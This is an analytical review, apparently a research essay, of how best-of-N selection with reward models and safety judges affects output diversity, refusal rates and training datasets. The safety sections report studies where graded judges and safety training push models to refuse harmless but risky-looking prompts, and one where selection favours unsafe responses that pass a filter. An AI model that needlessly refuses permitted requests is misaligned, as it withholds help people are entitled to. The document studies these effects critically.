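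The effect on variety depends on how common the style already is. If half of the base model's answers are lists and lists win 89.5% of their comparisons with prose, best-of-2 raises the share of lists to 70%. If only a tenth are lists, their share rises to 17%, and the effective number of formats increases from 1.38 to 1.58. Independent answers also differ in content, so the real win rate would probably be lower. The mix of dinners needn't change unless recipes for one dish are more often written as lists.

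Different judges can push outputs towards opposite lengths. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems, using correct answers of about 170 words, padded correct answers of about 480 words and incorrect answers. An older reward model was much more likely to choose the correct answer over the incorrect one when the correct answer was padded. Several newer models were less likely to choose the correct answer when it was padded, and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the earlier preference for length.

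They also measured the effect among candidates for the same prompt, which is what best-of-N depends on. With 64 candidates for each of 512 prompts, the correlation between reward and length averaged 0.10 in absolute value. Under the Gaussian model, a correlation that size can remove at most 1% of the variance in length. The length bias in these reward models was therefore too weak to make selected responses nearly the same length.

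The reward models' preferences about tone were more consistent. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers and found that all five models preferred a plain wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. When the researchers hedged the correct answers, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Best-of-N with such a judge would tend to remove hedged answers, whether or not the doubt was justified.

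Reward models can also favour the style of a particular family of language models. To test this, Fein and colleagues calculated how probable each of 4,800 responses was under ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They then subtracted the median of the other models from each model's figure, to remove the typicality that the models agree on and leave what is distinctive about that model's style. The correlation between this difference and reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual models. Some correlations were negative, meaning the reward model penalised the style.

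This probably matters most when the candidates come from several models, because a judge that favours one model's style could then repeatedly select that model's answers. In ordinary best-of-N, every candidate comes from the same base model, so their styles vary less. Even if a feature of style had a correlation of 0.4 with the judge's score within one prompt, selection at N = 10 would remove only about 10% of that feature's variance, although it would shift the average response by 0.6 standard deviations.

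### Equally good answers with different scores

Many questions have several equally good answers, and ideally a judge would score them the same. A reward model almost never does, so best-of-N selects one answer over another even when people have no preference between them.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared judges with people on questions of this kind. For each of 50 open-ended prompts, they made 10 pairs of responses and had 25 people compare each pair. They also had 25 people rate each of 750 single responses. With so many raters, you can distinguish a pair that people consider equal from one on which a few people happened to disagree. They then calculated how well the score differences from six reward models and four language-model judges followed the human preferences.

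Agreement was modest overall and lower still when they kept only the 60% of pairs that people rated most alike. These are the rank correlations for some of the judges:

| Judge | All 500 pairs | The 60% rated most alike |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B reward model | 0.404 | 0.205 |
| INF-ORM 70B reward model | 0.246 | 0.154 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B reward model | 0.172 | 0.032 |
| GPT-4o, grading overall quality | 0.239 | 0.179 |

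Correlations also fell on the pairs that divided the annotators most.

Part of the drop in correlation would occur even with a fairly good judge, because when people consider two responses nearly equal, there is little human preference for the judge's scores to follow. The table shows that the judge's ranking is a poor predictor of what people would choose when they have little preference, but it doesn't prove that judges become worse at these comparisons.

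This reduces the variety of dinners only if the arbitrary part of the score depends on the dish. Similar texts tend to get similar scores, so an arbitrary bonus may apply to pasta recipes in general. Every run of best-of-N would then favour pasta. Jiang and colleagues didn't test how much of the difference in scores depends on the kind of answer.

The choice of judge may also affect which answer benefits. *QUEST* (2026), a project on training AI research agents, used two judge models to rank the same three responses to each of 45 open-ended tasks. The average rank agreement was 0.674, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, and the disagreements were mostly about responses with close scores. Switching judges could therefore change which of several nearly equal answers the outputs converge on, but they might still converge.

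### How similar are the candidates already?

The rest of the Hivemind paper is about how varied model outputs are before any selection. Jiang and colleagues drew 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts from each of 25 models. In 79% of the sets of 50, the average similarity between response embeddings was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers. For a prompt asking for a metaphor about time, the responses seemed to fall into two groups, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

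In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute much of this. They repeated the metaphor experiment with 15 newer models and had a language model label what each response compared time to. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the 750 responses and weavers in only 13.6%, behind sculptors and pickpockets. In 2,150 responses shared by Jiang and colleagues, rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. The outputs were highly concentrated, but they had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones rather than two main groups. Time also drew some of the least varied metaphors of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

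Their second objection is to the baseline. Jiang and colleagues' only reference point was the similarity between responses to different prompts, about 0.1. Any two sensible answers to the same question will be more similar than that, since they share a topic and usually a format. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs passed the 0.8 threshold, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas.

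Some of the effect survives this stricter comparison. In one of the Hivemind paper's tests, 61.2% of same-prompt pairs passed the threshold, 1.9 to 3.1 times the rate for pairs with different ideas. But nobody has a matched set of human answers, so we can't tell whether the models are less varied than people. People might also use river metaphors for time often, since these metaphors are very old. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of them.

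They also reject the argument that only changes in training can solve the problem. Jiang and colleagues had tried one sampling method meant to increase variety, and most of the similarity remained. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the method was never shown to increase variety in the first place, and that rewording the prompt did increase the spread of the embeddings. The number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, however. (The two papers are closer in some versions than in others. One version of the Hivemind paper describes the two groups only as "visually prominent regions" and says that its reference point isn't a matched baseline.)

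Schaeffer and colleagues don't examine the comparison between judges and people, so their criticisms don't affect the correlations in the table above. Neither paper measures how best-of-N affects output diversity. A natural baseline for measuring this is the base model's unselected responses to the same prompt.

Still, the variety of the candidates limits what selection can do. Among the responses that offered a single metaphor, 85.1% used a river. If one base model had that share, all four candidates would use a river in 52% of best-of-4 runs, and even a judge that scored rivers lowest would have to return one. A judge that ranked rivers first would return one over 99.9% of the time. Outputs aren't always this concentrated. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that a model's outputs can be more varied than the target data, depending on the model and the dataset.

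### Noise and ties

A judge's preference for one mode has less effect if its scores also vary for reasons unrelated to mode. Suppose pasta makes up 60% of the candidates and scores half a point above every other dinner. If the scores don't vary in any other way, best-of-4 returns pasta 97.4% of the time. If each score also has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, best-of-4 returns pasta 72% of the time. This rises to 79% at N = 16, so the error slows the convergence but doesn't stop it.

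Random error in the scores and quality differences unrelated to the dish protect variety in the same way, but random error also lowers the quality of the winners, because an output may win by chance.

Ties have a similar effect. Suppose a judge comparing pasta with another dinner gives them the same score 67% of the time and scores pasta higher the rest of the time. Best-of-2 then raises pasta's share from 60% to 68%. Without ties, the share would be 84%.

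That tie rate comes from Landesberg's best-of-4 test of GPT-5 on 5,000 prompts. The correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores was 0.47 over the whole dataset, but only 0.27 among candidates for the same prompt. Most of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts, such as some questions getting better answers than others from every model. Those differences don't help best-of-N, which chooses among responses to a single prompt.

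As a result, selection captured 21% of the possible gain in quality, where 0% is a random pick and 100% is always picking the best candidate. The judge picked the best of the four 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. In a pilot with 24 prompts, Landesberg drew all the candidates from the same model, as in ordinary best-of-N, and selection captured only 2.2% of the possible gain.

Landesberg measured the quality of the selected responses but not their diversity. The claim that his judge would preserve much of the base model's variety is an inference from how best-of-N works. The inference is fairly safe where it rests on ties, because the choice between tied candidates is random. It is much less safe where it rests on the low correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores, because a judge that always put lists first might also correlate poorly without choosing at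 random.

Scoring the same responses several times helps distinguish noise from a stable preference. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had two small open models grade each response three times and compared their scores with those of nine human annotators. The correlations were only 0.275 and 0.340. As the title suggests, a judge can repeat its own scores without agreeing with people. Best-of-N selection with such a judge may lose variety without gaining much quality.

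More accurate judges can remove some of this accidental protection. Landesberg compared five judges on 500 prompts. Llama 3.3 70B had a within-prompt correlation of 0.23 and captured 18.6% of the possible gain, while GPT-5.2 had a correlation of 0.70 and captured 69.4%. Asking a judge to compare responses directly instead of scoring them separately can have a similar effect. When GPT-5 compared two responses directly, ties nearly disappeared and the captured gain rose from 21.1% to 61.2% on the same pairs. But with four candidates and a fixed budget, direct comparison did worse than separate scoring. Whether greater accuracy reduces variety depends on whether the best answers are concentrated in one mode.

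Developers can also break ties with something other than quality. In one test, Landesberg adjusted the judges' scores using response length, which separated many of the tied candidates. The captured gain rose by 2.6 percentage points on average, but the judges' agreement with the reference scores about which of two responses was better fell by 3.7 points. An adjustment like this replaces a random choice among tied responses with a rule based on style, so those responses no longer have an equal chance of selection.

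## What is different when the judge scores safety?

Two very different answers to the same prompt can both be safe, such as a refusal and an explanation that leaves out the dangerous details. A judge that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" gives both the same score, so best-of-N picks between them at random. If the judge instead returns a grade, such as a probability of harm, it usually scores them differently, and best-of-N favours the one rated less risky.

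### Refusals and helpful answers

Suppose someone asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, in words that often lead the base model to give unsafe answers. The model refuses 20% of the time. Another 10% of its responses are helpful and safe, explaining which products to keep apart and what to do after an accident. The remaining 70% are unsafe because they explain how to produce a toxic gas.

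If either kind of judge recognises every unsafe answer, then with N = 8 an unsafe answer wins only if all eight candidates are unsafe, which has probability $0.7^8$, or 5.8%. With a yes-or-no verdict, the safe candidates tie, so refusals remain twice as common as helpful answers, at 63% and 31%.

If a graded judge scores every refusal above every helpful answer, a refusal wins when at least one of the eight candidates is a refusal, which has probability $1 - 0.8^8$, or 83%. A helpful answer wins only if none of them is a refusal and at least one is helpful, which has probability $0.8^8 - 0.7^8$, or 11%.

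| N | Unsafe, either judge | Yes-or-no: refusals | Yes-or-no: helpful | Graded: refusals | Graded: helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| 4 | 24% | 51% | 25% | 59% | 17% |
| 8 | 5.8% | 63% | 31% | 83% | 11% |
| 16 | 0.3% | 66% | 33% | 97% | 2.5% |

With the yes-or-no judge, the shares settle at two thirds and one third. With the graded judge, helpful answers become more common at first as they replace unsafe ones, but refusals then replace the helpful answers. The unsafe share is the same for both judges at every N, so an evaluation that counted only unsafe answers would show no difference between the judges.

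Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so it would choose the refusal even if a classifier estimated the probability of harm at 0.1% for the refusal and 1% for the helpful answer. Both would pass any sensible safety threshold. Best-of-N also ranks refusals against each other, and a bare "I can't help with that" may score as slightly safer than a refusal that names the products to keep apart.

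### Do graded judges prefer refusals?

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write five responses to each query, ranging from a flat refusal to a full answer. They then scored the responses with five reward models and with GPT-4o as a grader. Several of these judges, but not all, ranked the flat refusal highest when the prompt stated a malicious motive. Partial compliance, which gives general information without usable details, often scored lowest of the four kinds of refusal, but the 480 people in a related experiment liked it best of the four.

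However, two of the reward models ranked full answers first on a set of more openly harmful queries, whatever the user's motive. The reward models were also general judges of quality rather than safety classifiers, so the study shows only that a graded judge can favour flat refusals.

### Mistakes in a yes-or-no verdict

If the yes-or-no judge in the example wrongly failed half of the helpful answers because they mention dangerous chemicals, refusals would make up 80% of the passing responses instead of 67%.

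A judge can also make the opposite mistake and pass unsafe answers. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. On one test set, Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 responses that people had labelled harmful, or 11%, and never confidently flagged a harmless one. If the yes-or-no judge in the example missed 11% of unsafe answers, 22% of the selected answers would be unsafe at N = 8. Drawing more candidates could not reduce that share below about 20%.

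Developers may also combine a yes-or-no filter with a second score. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies a system that discards responses that fail a safety filter and then picks the one with the highest reward. With ShieldGemma-2B as the filter, the share of unsafe selections rose from 12.1% at N = 1 to 14.8% at N = 256. At N = 256, nearly all of the unsafe selections had passed the filter and received a higher reward than safe responses. The second score also breaks ties among safe responses, so their relative shares can change.

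### Tests of best-of-N itself

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) provide the closest direct evidence of a drift towards refusals. At each turn of a conversation, they drew 16 responses, ranked them with a preference model and showed the two least harmful to people who were trying to provoke bad behaviour. Of the four kinds of system they tested, this one was the hardest to provoke at every model size. But they noted that such systems "tend to be harmless by being evasive". The preference model was trained on judgements of both helpfulness and harmlessness, partly because refusing is an easy way to be harmless.

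That remark fits the worked example, but it is a qualitative impression. Ganguli and colleagues didn't compare the number of refusals before and after selection or try a yes-or-no judge.

Later experiments mostly measure something other than diversity. *Saffron-1* (2025) includes best-of-N with scores from Llama Guard 3 1B, a small safety classifier, but measures safety by how often attacks succeed. *Safety Game* (2025) selects responses by constrained optimisation rather than ordinary best-of-N. It also measures the quality of refusals, which is different from their variety. With three of the Llama models, its method selected safe responses most often and had the highest refusal quality, so safer selections don't have to mean curter refusals.

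None of these studies compared selecting responses by a classifier's probability of harm with selecting them by a yes-or-no verdict. A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could draw one pool of responses per prompt, score it with the classifier, and select from it both ways, breaking ties between verdicts at random. They could then compare the share of refusals and the variety of the other safe answers.

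### Evidence from reinforcement learning

Much more evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where a judge's scores change the model itself. Training on even a yes-or-no verdict can lead a model to produce almost nothing but refusals. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes one experiment in which Qwen3-4B was trained with a reward of 1 for a safe response and 0 for anything else. In the model's non-reasoning mode, the refusal rate on a test set of mostly harmful prompts rose from 12.9% to 96.6%.

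Best-of-N with the same verdict would probably have had a much smaller effect. Before training, an independent classifier rated 64.7% of the responses safe, so most of the safe ones weren't refusals. If refusals made up the same share of the safe responses to every prompt, removing all the unsafe responses would have raised refusals to only about 20% of responses.

One likely reason for the difference is that training on one prompt also changes the model's answers to others. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals of harmful requests. As the models refused more harmful prompts, they also refused more harmless prompts that resembled them. The researchers traced this to similar gradients, so training on either type of prompt adjusts the model in similar ways. Their experiments used supervised fine-tuning,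 so applying the explanation to reinforcement learning is an inference. Best-of-N doesn't change the model, so selecting a refusal for one prompt doesn't affect the answers to others.

The Qwen researchers also tried a reward that scored helpfulness and penalised both unsafe answers and refusals. Refusals fell to 5.3%, while the independent classifier still rated 98.1% of responses safe. A second, stricter judge rated only 86.5% safe, compared with 99.7% for the model trained on the yes-or-no verdict, so the extra helpfulness may have reduced safety somewhat.

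Lee and colleagues used Jev's probability of harm as a graded reward for harmful prompts. After training, the average length of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to ordinary instructions fell from 444 tokens to 183 in one run and 283 in another. Refusals are an unlikely explanation, because these instructions were harmless and the reward for harmless prompts penalised refusals. That reward didn't depend on quality, however, so a brief answer could score as high as a full one.

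Adding a helpfulness term for harmless prompts had these effects on Llama 3.1 8B:

| | Before training | Safety reward | With helpfulness term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, tokens | 444 | 183 / 283 | 316 / 307 |
| Preferred to the original model's answers | – | 23% / 34% | 59% / 53% |
| Successful attacks | 28.7% | 4.0% / 15.3% | 1.7% / 3.3% |
| Refusals of harmless but risky-looking prompts | 28.7% | 25.6% / 15.7% | 42.8% / 22.9% |

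The two figures in each cell are from separate runs. The answers became longer and better, and attacks succeeded less often, but needless refusals increased. By contrast, *SafeSearch* (2025), which trains AI search agents, found that needless refusals more than doubled without the helpfulness reward. A helpfulness term may therefore reduce refusals in some set-ups, but it doesn't do so reliably.

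The study of Jev also measured how often a judge's scores tie. Training drew eight responses to each prompt. When the judge answered only yes or no, all eight responses to a harmful prompt got the same reward 92% of the time on Llama. When the reward was the judge's probability instead, this happened 70% to 75% of the time on Llama and about 40% on Qwen2.5-7B. Best-of-8 would choose at random in all those cases. The figures cover whole training runs, though, and the responses probably became more alike as training went on.

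A yes-or-no verdict may be better for variety, but it can make training less safe. When the verdict was the reward, harmful responses that Jev confidently passed rose from 2.4% to 3.9% of responses to harmful prompts in one run and from 2.0% to 3.7% in the other. They became less common when the probability was the reward.

Graded scores don't always produce evasive models. *Constitutional AI* (2022) reports that an earlier model trained on human feedback often gave canned replies to sensitive questions, while a model trained on AI feedback about harmlessness was "virtually never evasive".

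### Rewarding safe help

Developers can also reward helpfulness along with safety. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, the reward is a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. Helpfulness includes explaining a refusal and suggesting safe alternatives, so a bare refusal gets a low reward even though it is perfectly safe.

OpenAI compared a model trained this way with an otherwise similar refusal-trained model. Human reviewers rated 90% of the first model's responses safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the first model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. The experiment used reinforcement learning and didn't measure diversity.

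The same product could be used as a best-of-N score. In the cleaning-products example, a refusal might score 1 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness, giving 0.2, while a helpful answer might score 0.95 and 0.8, giving 0.76. Best-of-8 would then return helpful answers 57% of the time and refusals 37% of the time. At N = 32, 97% of the selected answers would be helpful, so selection would still concentrate on one kind of answer, though a more useful one.

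### Stock refusals as training data

Refusals are often nearly identical in both wording and content. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports that when Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct always chose the most likely next token, 87 of its 91 refusals of harmful prompts began "I'm sorry, but I". If a graded judge selects such refusals and a developer trains a model on them, the repeated wording can itself cause problems.

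Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. The safety examples explained why a request was harmful, and the researchers varied what came before the explanation. They then measured how often the model answered harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones:

| Opening of the safety examples | Harmless lookalikes answered |
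|---|---|
| Stock refusal | 39% |
| "Thank you for asking!" | 44% |
| Refusal in 15 different styles | 55% |
| None, explanation only | 71% |

The thank-you opening did almost as much damage as the stock refusal, although it doesn't refuse anything. This suggests that much of the problem comes from repetition. The models trained with a stock refusal also began their answers to harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes more predictably, with lower entropy over the first token.

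Removing the opening had little effect on safety. On one set of harmful requests, the model complied 2% of the time in all four cases. On another, compliance was 2% with the stock refusal and 6% with the explanation alone. Kim and Kim edited existing responses rather than selecting them with best-of-N, so the study shows only what could happen if selection produced a dataset full of stock refusals.

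### When uniform refusals are wanted

For some requests, it is unsafe for the model's decision to vary between samples. If a model refuses a request for help with a bombing 99% of the time, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer, so the developer wants a graded judge to push the refusal rate towards 100%. OpenAI's safe-completion policy also still calls for a clear refusal when users state an intent to cause harm, even if the information they ask for would otherwise be allowed.

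Uniform wording can be useful in these cases too. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* uses the predictable opening to detect that a model is about to refuse, then keeps that opening when the developer has made sampling very random. Without this step, 43% of the samples departed from the opening within four tokens, and about half of those no longer matched any known refusal opening.

Uniform refusals are harder to justify when a request has ordinary uses, as the question about cleaning products does. A refusal withholds safety advice from people who need it, and an answer can often give that advice without the dangerous part. User preferences can't determine what a model should withhold, because participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment liked full answers best even when playing someone with a malicious motive.

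## What happens to a dataset that keeps only the top response to each prompt?

A dataset with one response per prompt contains no record of how else the model might have answered. Picking that response at random would still keep uncommon kinds of answers in the dataset at their usual rate, but a judge can select the same kind for almost every prompt, so the others nearly disappear.

### Variety between prompts and within them

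Responses in a dataset differ because the prompts differ and because the model can answer each prompt in several ways. For a numerical feature such as length, the total variance is the variance across prompts in average response length plus the average variance among responses to the same prompt.

Suppose we measure response length in hundreds of words, and its variance is 9 between prompts and 1 within prompts. A dataset with one random response to each of many prompts then has a variance of about 10. The total would be the same if both parts were 5, so nobody could distinguish the two cases from single responses. They are easy to distinguish with two random responses per prompt, because half the average squared difference within each pair estimates the variance within prompts.

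Professional prompt writers have the same difficulty. In interviews for *Beyond One Output* (2026), one participant pointed out that a single output from one model could have come from another model. A second participant had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts hundreds of times by hand to find rare behaviours.

A dataset with one response per prompt can still be varied as a whole. Take 1,000 different prompts, each with a common answer that the model gives 60% of the time, a less common one (30%) and a rare one (10%), like the pasta, curry and omelettes above. Picking one response to each prompt at random gives about 600 common answers, 300 less common ones and 100 rare ones. This data never includes two answers to the same prompt, but it still shows a model trained on it that unusual answers are sometimes appropriate. If a judge prefers more common answers, best-of-4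 instead gives about 974 common answers, 26 less common ones and usually no rare ones.

Keeping more random responses makes each prompt's record more complete. With four, the rare answer appears for 34% of prompts instead of 10%.

### Why many prompts can keep a dataset varied

Havrilla and colleagues found in their survey that many synthetic-data methods get their diversity simply by starting from a large set of seed prompts. This works well for varying the subject matter, because a question about dinner and one about bicycles will get different answers however narrow the judge's criteria are.

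Keeping only the top response to each prompt also makes the loss of diversity within prompts hard to notice. Jiang and colleagues found an average embedding similarity of about 0.1 between responses to different prompts, and usually above 0.8 between responses to the same prompt. With one response per prompt, a metric can compare only responses to different prompts, so the measured diversity (one minus average similarity) would be about 0.90. If selection then reduced each prompt's possible responses to a single one, whose embedding pointed in the same direction as their old average, the similarity across prompts would rise from 0.1 to 0.1/0.8, or 0.125. The measured diversity would fall only to 0.875.

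However, using different prompts preserves diversity only in features that depend on the prompt. A judge's preference for a style, such as numbered lists, applies to every prompt. Suppose half of the base model's answers to every prompt are lists and the judge always ranks lists above prose. With N = 4, lists make up 94% of the dataset. Adding another million prompts wouldn't help, because 94% of the new answers would be lists too.

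*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) argues, but does not show experimentally, that this is the most important problem with rejection sampling, because repeated fine-tuning on top outputs can draw a model towards whatever patterns the scorer favours.

### How many responses should a dataset keep?

In *Escaping the Mode Lottery*, Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026) present a theory of single-response datasets and experiments on them. They use "mode lottery" to mean training on whichever valid answer happens to make it into the dataset while the others are left out.

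They start from the training loss, which measures how improbable a model finds the responses in the dataset. The average loss over a dataset is an estimate of the average over all possible prompts and responses, and like any estimate it varies with the sample. With $M$ prompts and $K$ random responses to each, its variance for a fixed model is

$$\frac{V_{\text{between}}}{M} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{MK}.$$

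$V_{\text{between}}$ is how much the average loss varies from prompt to prompt, $V_{\text{within}}$ is how much the loss varies among responses to the same prompt, and $N_p$ is the number of prompts. More responses per prompt reduce only the second term. If both variances are 1 and there are 1,000 prompts, the total is 0.002 with one response per prompt and 0.00125 with four, and it can never fall below 0.001. Amin and colleagues also prove bounds with the same structure on how well a trained model generalises.

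If a prompt-response pair cost the same whether or not its prompt was new, one response per prompt would be the best choice. With 4,000 pairs, using 4,000 prompts with one response each gives a variance of 0.0005, well below the 0.00125 from 1,000 prompts with four each. The reason to keep several responses per prompt is that new prompts often cost more, since people have to write, check or license them, while extra responses take only some computation.

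Let a prompt cost $C_p$ and a response $C_r$, so that a budget $B$ pays for $M = B/(C_p + K C_r)$ prompts. Substituting this into the variance leaves two terms that depend on $K$. One, $V_{\text{between}} C_r K$, grows because extra responses leave less money for prompts. The other, $V_{\text{within}} C_p / K$, shrinks because the responses average out. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

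$$K^* = \sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{V_{\text{between}}} \cdot \frac{C_p}{C_r}}.$$

If the variances are equal and a prompt costs ten times as much as a response, the best number of responses to keep per prompt is about 3. This number grows with the square root of the cost ratio, so prompts would have to become four times as expensive to double it. Keeping two responses beats keeping one only if the variance ratio exceeds $2C_r/C_p$.

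Amin and colleagues estimated the ratio for four datasets using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then fine-tuned that model on one or two random responses per prompt and measured its loss on responses to new prompts:

| Dataset | Within ÷ between | $K^*$ if prompts cost 10× | Loss, one response | Loss, two responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming) | 1.10 | 3.3 | 0.792 | 0.712 |
| Gold (instructions) | 0.75 | 2.7 | 1.556 | 1.515 |
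| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 0.14 | 1.2 | 1.052 | 1.038 |
| Nectar (dialogue) | 0.12 | 1.1 | 0.909 | 0.893 |

The two datasets with high ratios gained most, as the theory predicts, but there are only four datasets, and the bottom two are in the wrong order. Extra training doesn't explain the gains, because every model took the same number of training steps. The one-response models had less data, so they saw each example more often.

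This ratio measures variation in loss, not variety in content. If a model assigns equal probability to a pasta recipe and a curry recipe, they have the same loss and add nothing to $V_{\text{within}}$, even though their content differs. A low ratio is therefore a reason to collect more prompts, but it doesn't prove that the answers to each prompt are alike.

### Which mode wins as the pool grows

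The rule for $K^*$ assumes random selection, which ignores the scores and so gives the same average training signal as the full set of candidates. Selecting the top $K$ responses changes that signal, and Amin and colleagues prove that under certain conditions a larger pool makes the change worse.

Let $S_m(t)$ be the share of mode $m$'s responses that score at least $t$. Mode $m^*$ dominates the upper tail if, for some $\gamma > 0$ and every sufficiently high $t$, all the other modes satisfy

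$$S_m(t) \le S_{m^*}(t)^{1+\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 1$, if 1 in 100 omelettes clears a bar, at most 1 in 10,000 pastas does. Suppose a tenth of the candidates are omelettes and the rest pastas. In a pool of 1,000, we expect about one omelette and at most 0.09 pastas to clear that bar. In a pool of 10,000, we can raise the bar until only 1 in 1,000 omelettes and at most 1 in a million pastas clear it. We then still expect about one omelette, but at most 0.009 pastas. As the pool grows, the chance that all of the top $K$ are omelettes approaches 100%. Under some technical assumptions about the gradients (the adjustments that training makes to the model), the average gradient then approaches the one that omelettes alone would produce.

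Drawing more candidates per prompt only makes the selection follow the judge's preference more strictly. The kind of response that dominates the dataset needn't have the highest average score. A kind with a lower average can dominate if its scores vary more, because only the highest-scoring responses are kept.

The condition is fairly demanding. It fails when the scores in two modes follow bell curves with the same variance but different averages. The mode with the higher average still takes over eventually, but slowly, as in the earlier example where pasta had a half-point advantage and noisy scores. The theorem also doesn't cover yes-or-no verdicts, because responses from several modes share the top score.

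### A simulation with three modes

Nobody knows the true mix of modes for real language models, so Amin and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial problem. Each prompt is a list of five random numbers. The correct response is a number calculated from the prompt, plus an offset of −1.5, 0 or +1.5 with equal probability, plus a little noise. All three offsets are equally valid, but the judge scores responses higher when they are near the middle one.

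The variance of the loss followed the formula. The researchers compared values of $K$ from 1 to 16 under a fixed budget, with prompts that cost four times as much as responses. The best results came at $K$ of around 6 to 8, slightly above the predicted 5.3.

They then compared rules for keeping 4 of 32 candidates. Random selection gave the right gradient on average but was noisy, since four random responses miss at least one of the three modes 56% of the time. The top four come almost entirely from the middle mode, because more than 99.8% of pools contain at least four middle responses. Keeping them biased the gradient so strongly that, on average, it pointed partly away from the direction that would have improved the model. Choosing for both quality and variety gave less noisy results than random selection.

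Increasing the pool from 8 to 128 candidates strengthened the bias, as the theorem predicts. Only 26% of pools of 8 contain four middle responses, so the judge often has to accept some others, but nearly every pool of 128 contains enough. A small transformer trained on short token sequences gave the same ranking of the selection rules.

Selecting the top-scoring response was bound to do badly here, because the researchers defined all three modes as equally good but gave the judge a preference for the middle one. Amin and colleagues present the result as a mismatch between targets rather than a failure of optimisation. If the middle answers really were better, selecting them would be correct.

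### Fine-tuning on random, top-scoring and diverse responses

The main test used Gold, with 800 training prompts and 64 candidate responses to each. Amin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on responses chosen by one of four rules: at random, by reward, by how much they differed from one another, or by a mixture of reward and variety. They then sampled 16 responses to each new prompt and measured the embedding diversity of those responses.

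| Selection rule | Responses kept | Loss | Diversity | Best reward among 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 1.556 | 0.301 | 10.63 |
| Random | 4 | 1.488 | 0.304 | 9.18 |
| Random | 16 | 1.441 | 0.287 | 8.30 |
| Top-scoring | 1 | 1.602 | 0.259 | 13.04 |
| Top-scoring | 4 | 1.534 | 0.257 | 12.38 |
| Top-scoring | 16 | 1.483 | 0.240 | 11.15 |
| Diverse | 4 | 1.487 | 0.293 | 9.19 |
| Diverse | 16 | 1.446 | 0.333 | 8.43 |
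| Mixed | 4 | 1.503 | 0.281 | 11.02 |
| Mixed | 16 | 1.449 | 0.286 | 9.28 |

When the training data had one response per prompt, choosing the top scorer instead of a random response lowered the trained model's diversity by 14%, from 0.301 to 0.259, and raised its reward. The drop in diversity was about as large with 4 or 16 responses per prompt. This is fairly direct evidence that selecting training data by score makes a model's answers to the same prompt less varied.

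Keeping more randomly chosen responses per prompt didn't make the model's answers more varied. Diversity was 0.301 with one response and 0.287 with sixteen, although the loss improved steadily. The model probably learned how varied its answers should be from the dataset as a whole, so it didn't need several answers to the same prompt. On this evidence, which response is kept affects diversity more than how many are kept.

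Choosing dissimilar responses increased diversity only when the dataset kept many responses per prompt. With two per prompt, the diverse rule scored 0.272 for diversity, below the 0.308 from random selection, and it surpassed random selection only at eight. The mixed rule with sixteen responses per prompt covered the held-out answers best, but all the coverage scores were between 0.776 and 0.807.

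The loss figures are almost bound to favour random selection, because they measure how well the model predicts other responses from the same dataset. Amin and colleagues note that Gold's responses came from small, fairly weak models. A model that imitates those responses closely isn't necessarily a better assistant, and a developer who cares about reward might reasonably prefer to keep the top-scoring response.

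On CodeContests, by contrast, top-scoring selection gave higher diversity than random selection. The figures were 0.371 and 0.326 with one response per problem, and top-scoring selection was also ahead with two and four. The model trained on the top two responses solved 19% of the test problems at least once in 16 attempts, the best result of any rule, but two random responses gave 17%, a difference of only two problems out of 100. The diversity figures are also less reliable for code, since general-purpose embeddings can place two programs far apart even if they use the same algorithm. Still, the result fits the mathematics of a single prompt, where selection can widen the spread if high scores go to less common answers.

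### When prompts repeat one another

Large datasets often contain the same question in different words, so keeping one random response to each wording can work much like keeping several responses to one prompt. If 1,000 prompts are 10 questions with 100 wordings each, the dataset has about 100 answers to each question.

To test this, Amin and colleagues built MOSAIC-1K, a set of 1,000 tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote four versions of each prompt and four different responses to each version. They then fine-tuned on several combinations:

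| Training data for each task | Loss |
|---|---|
| One prompt, one response | 1.691 |
| One prompt, four responses | 1.622 |
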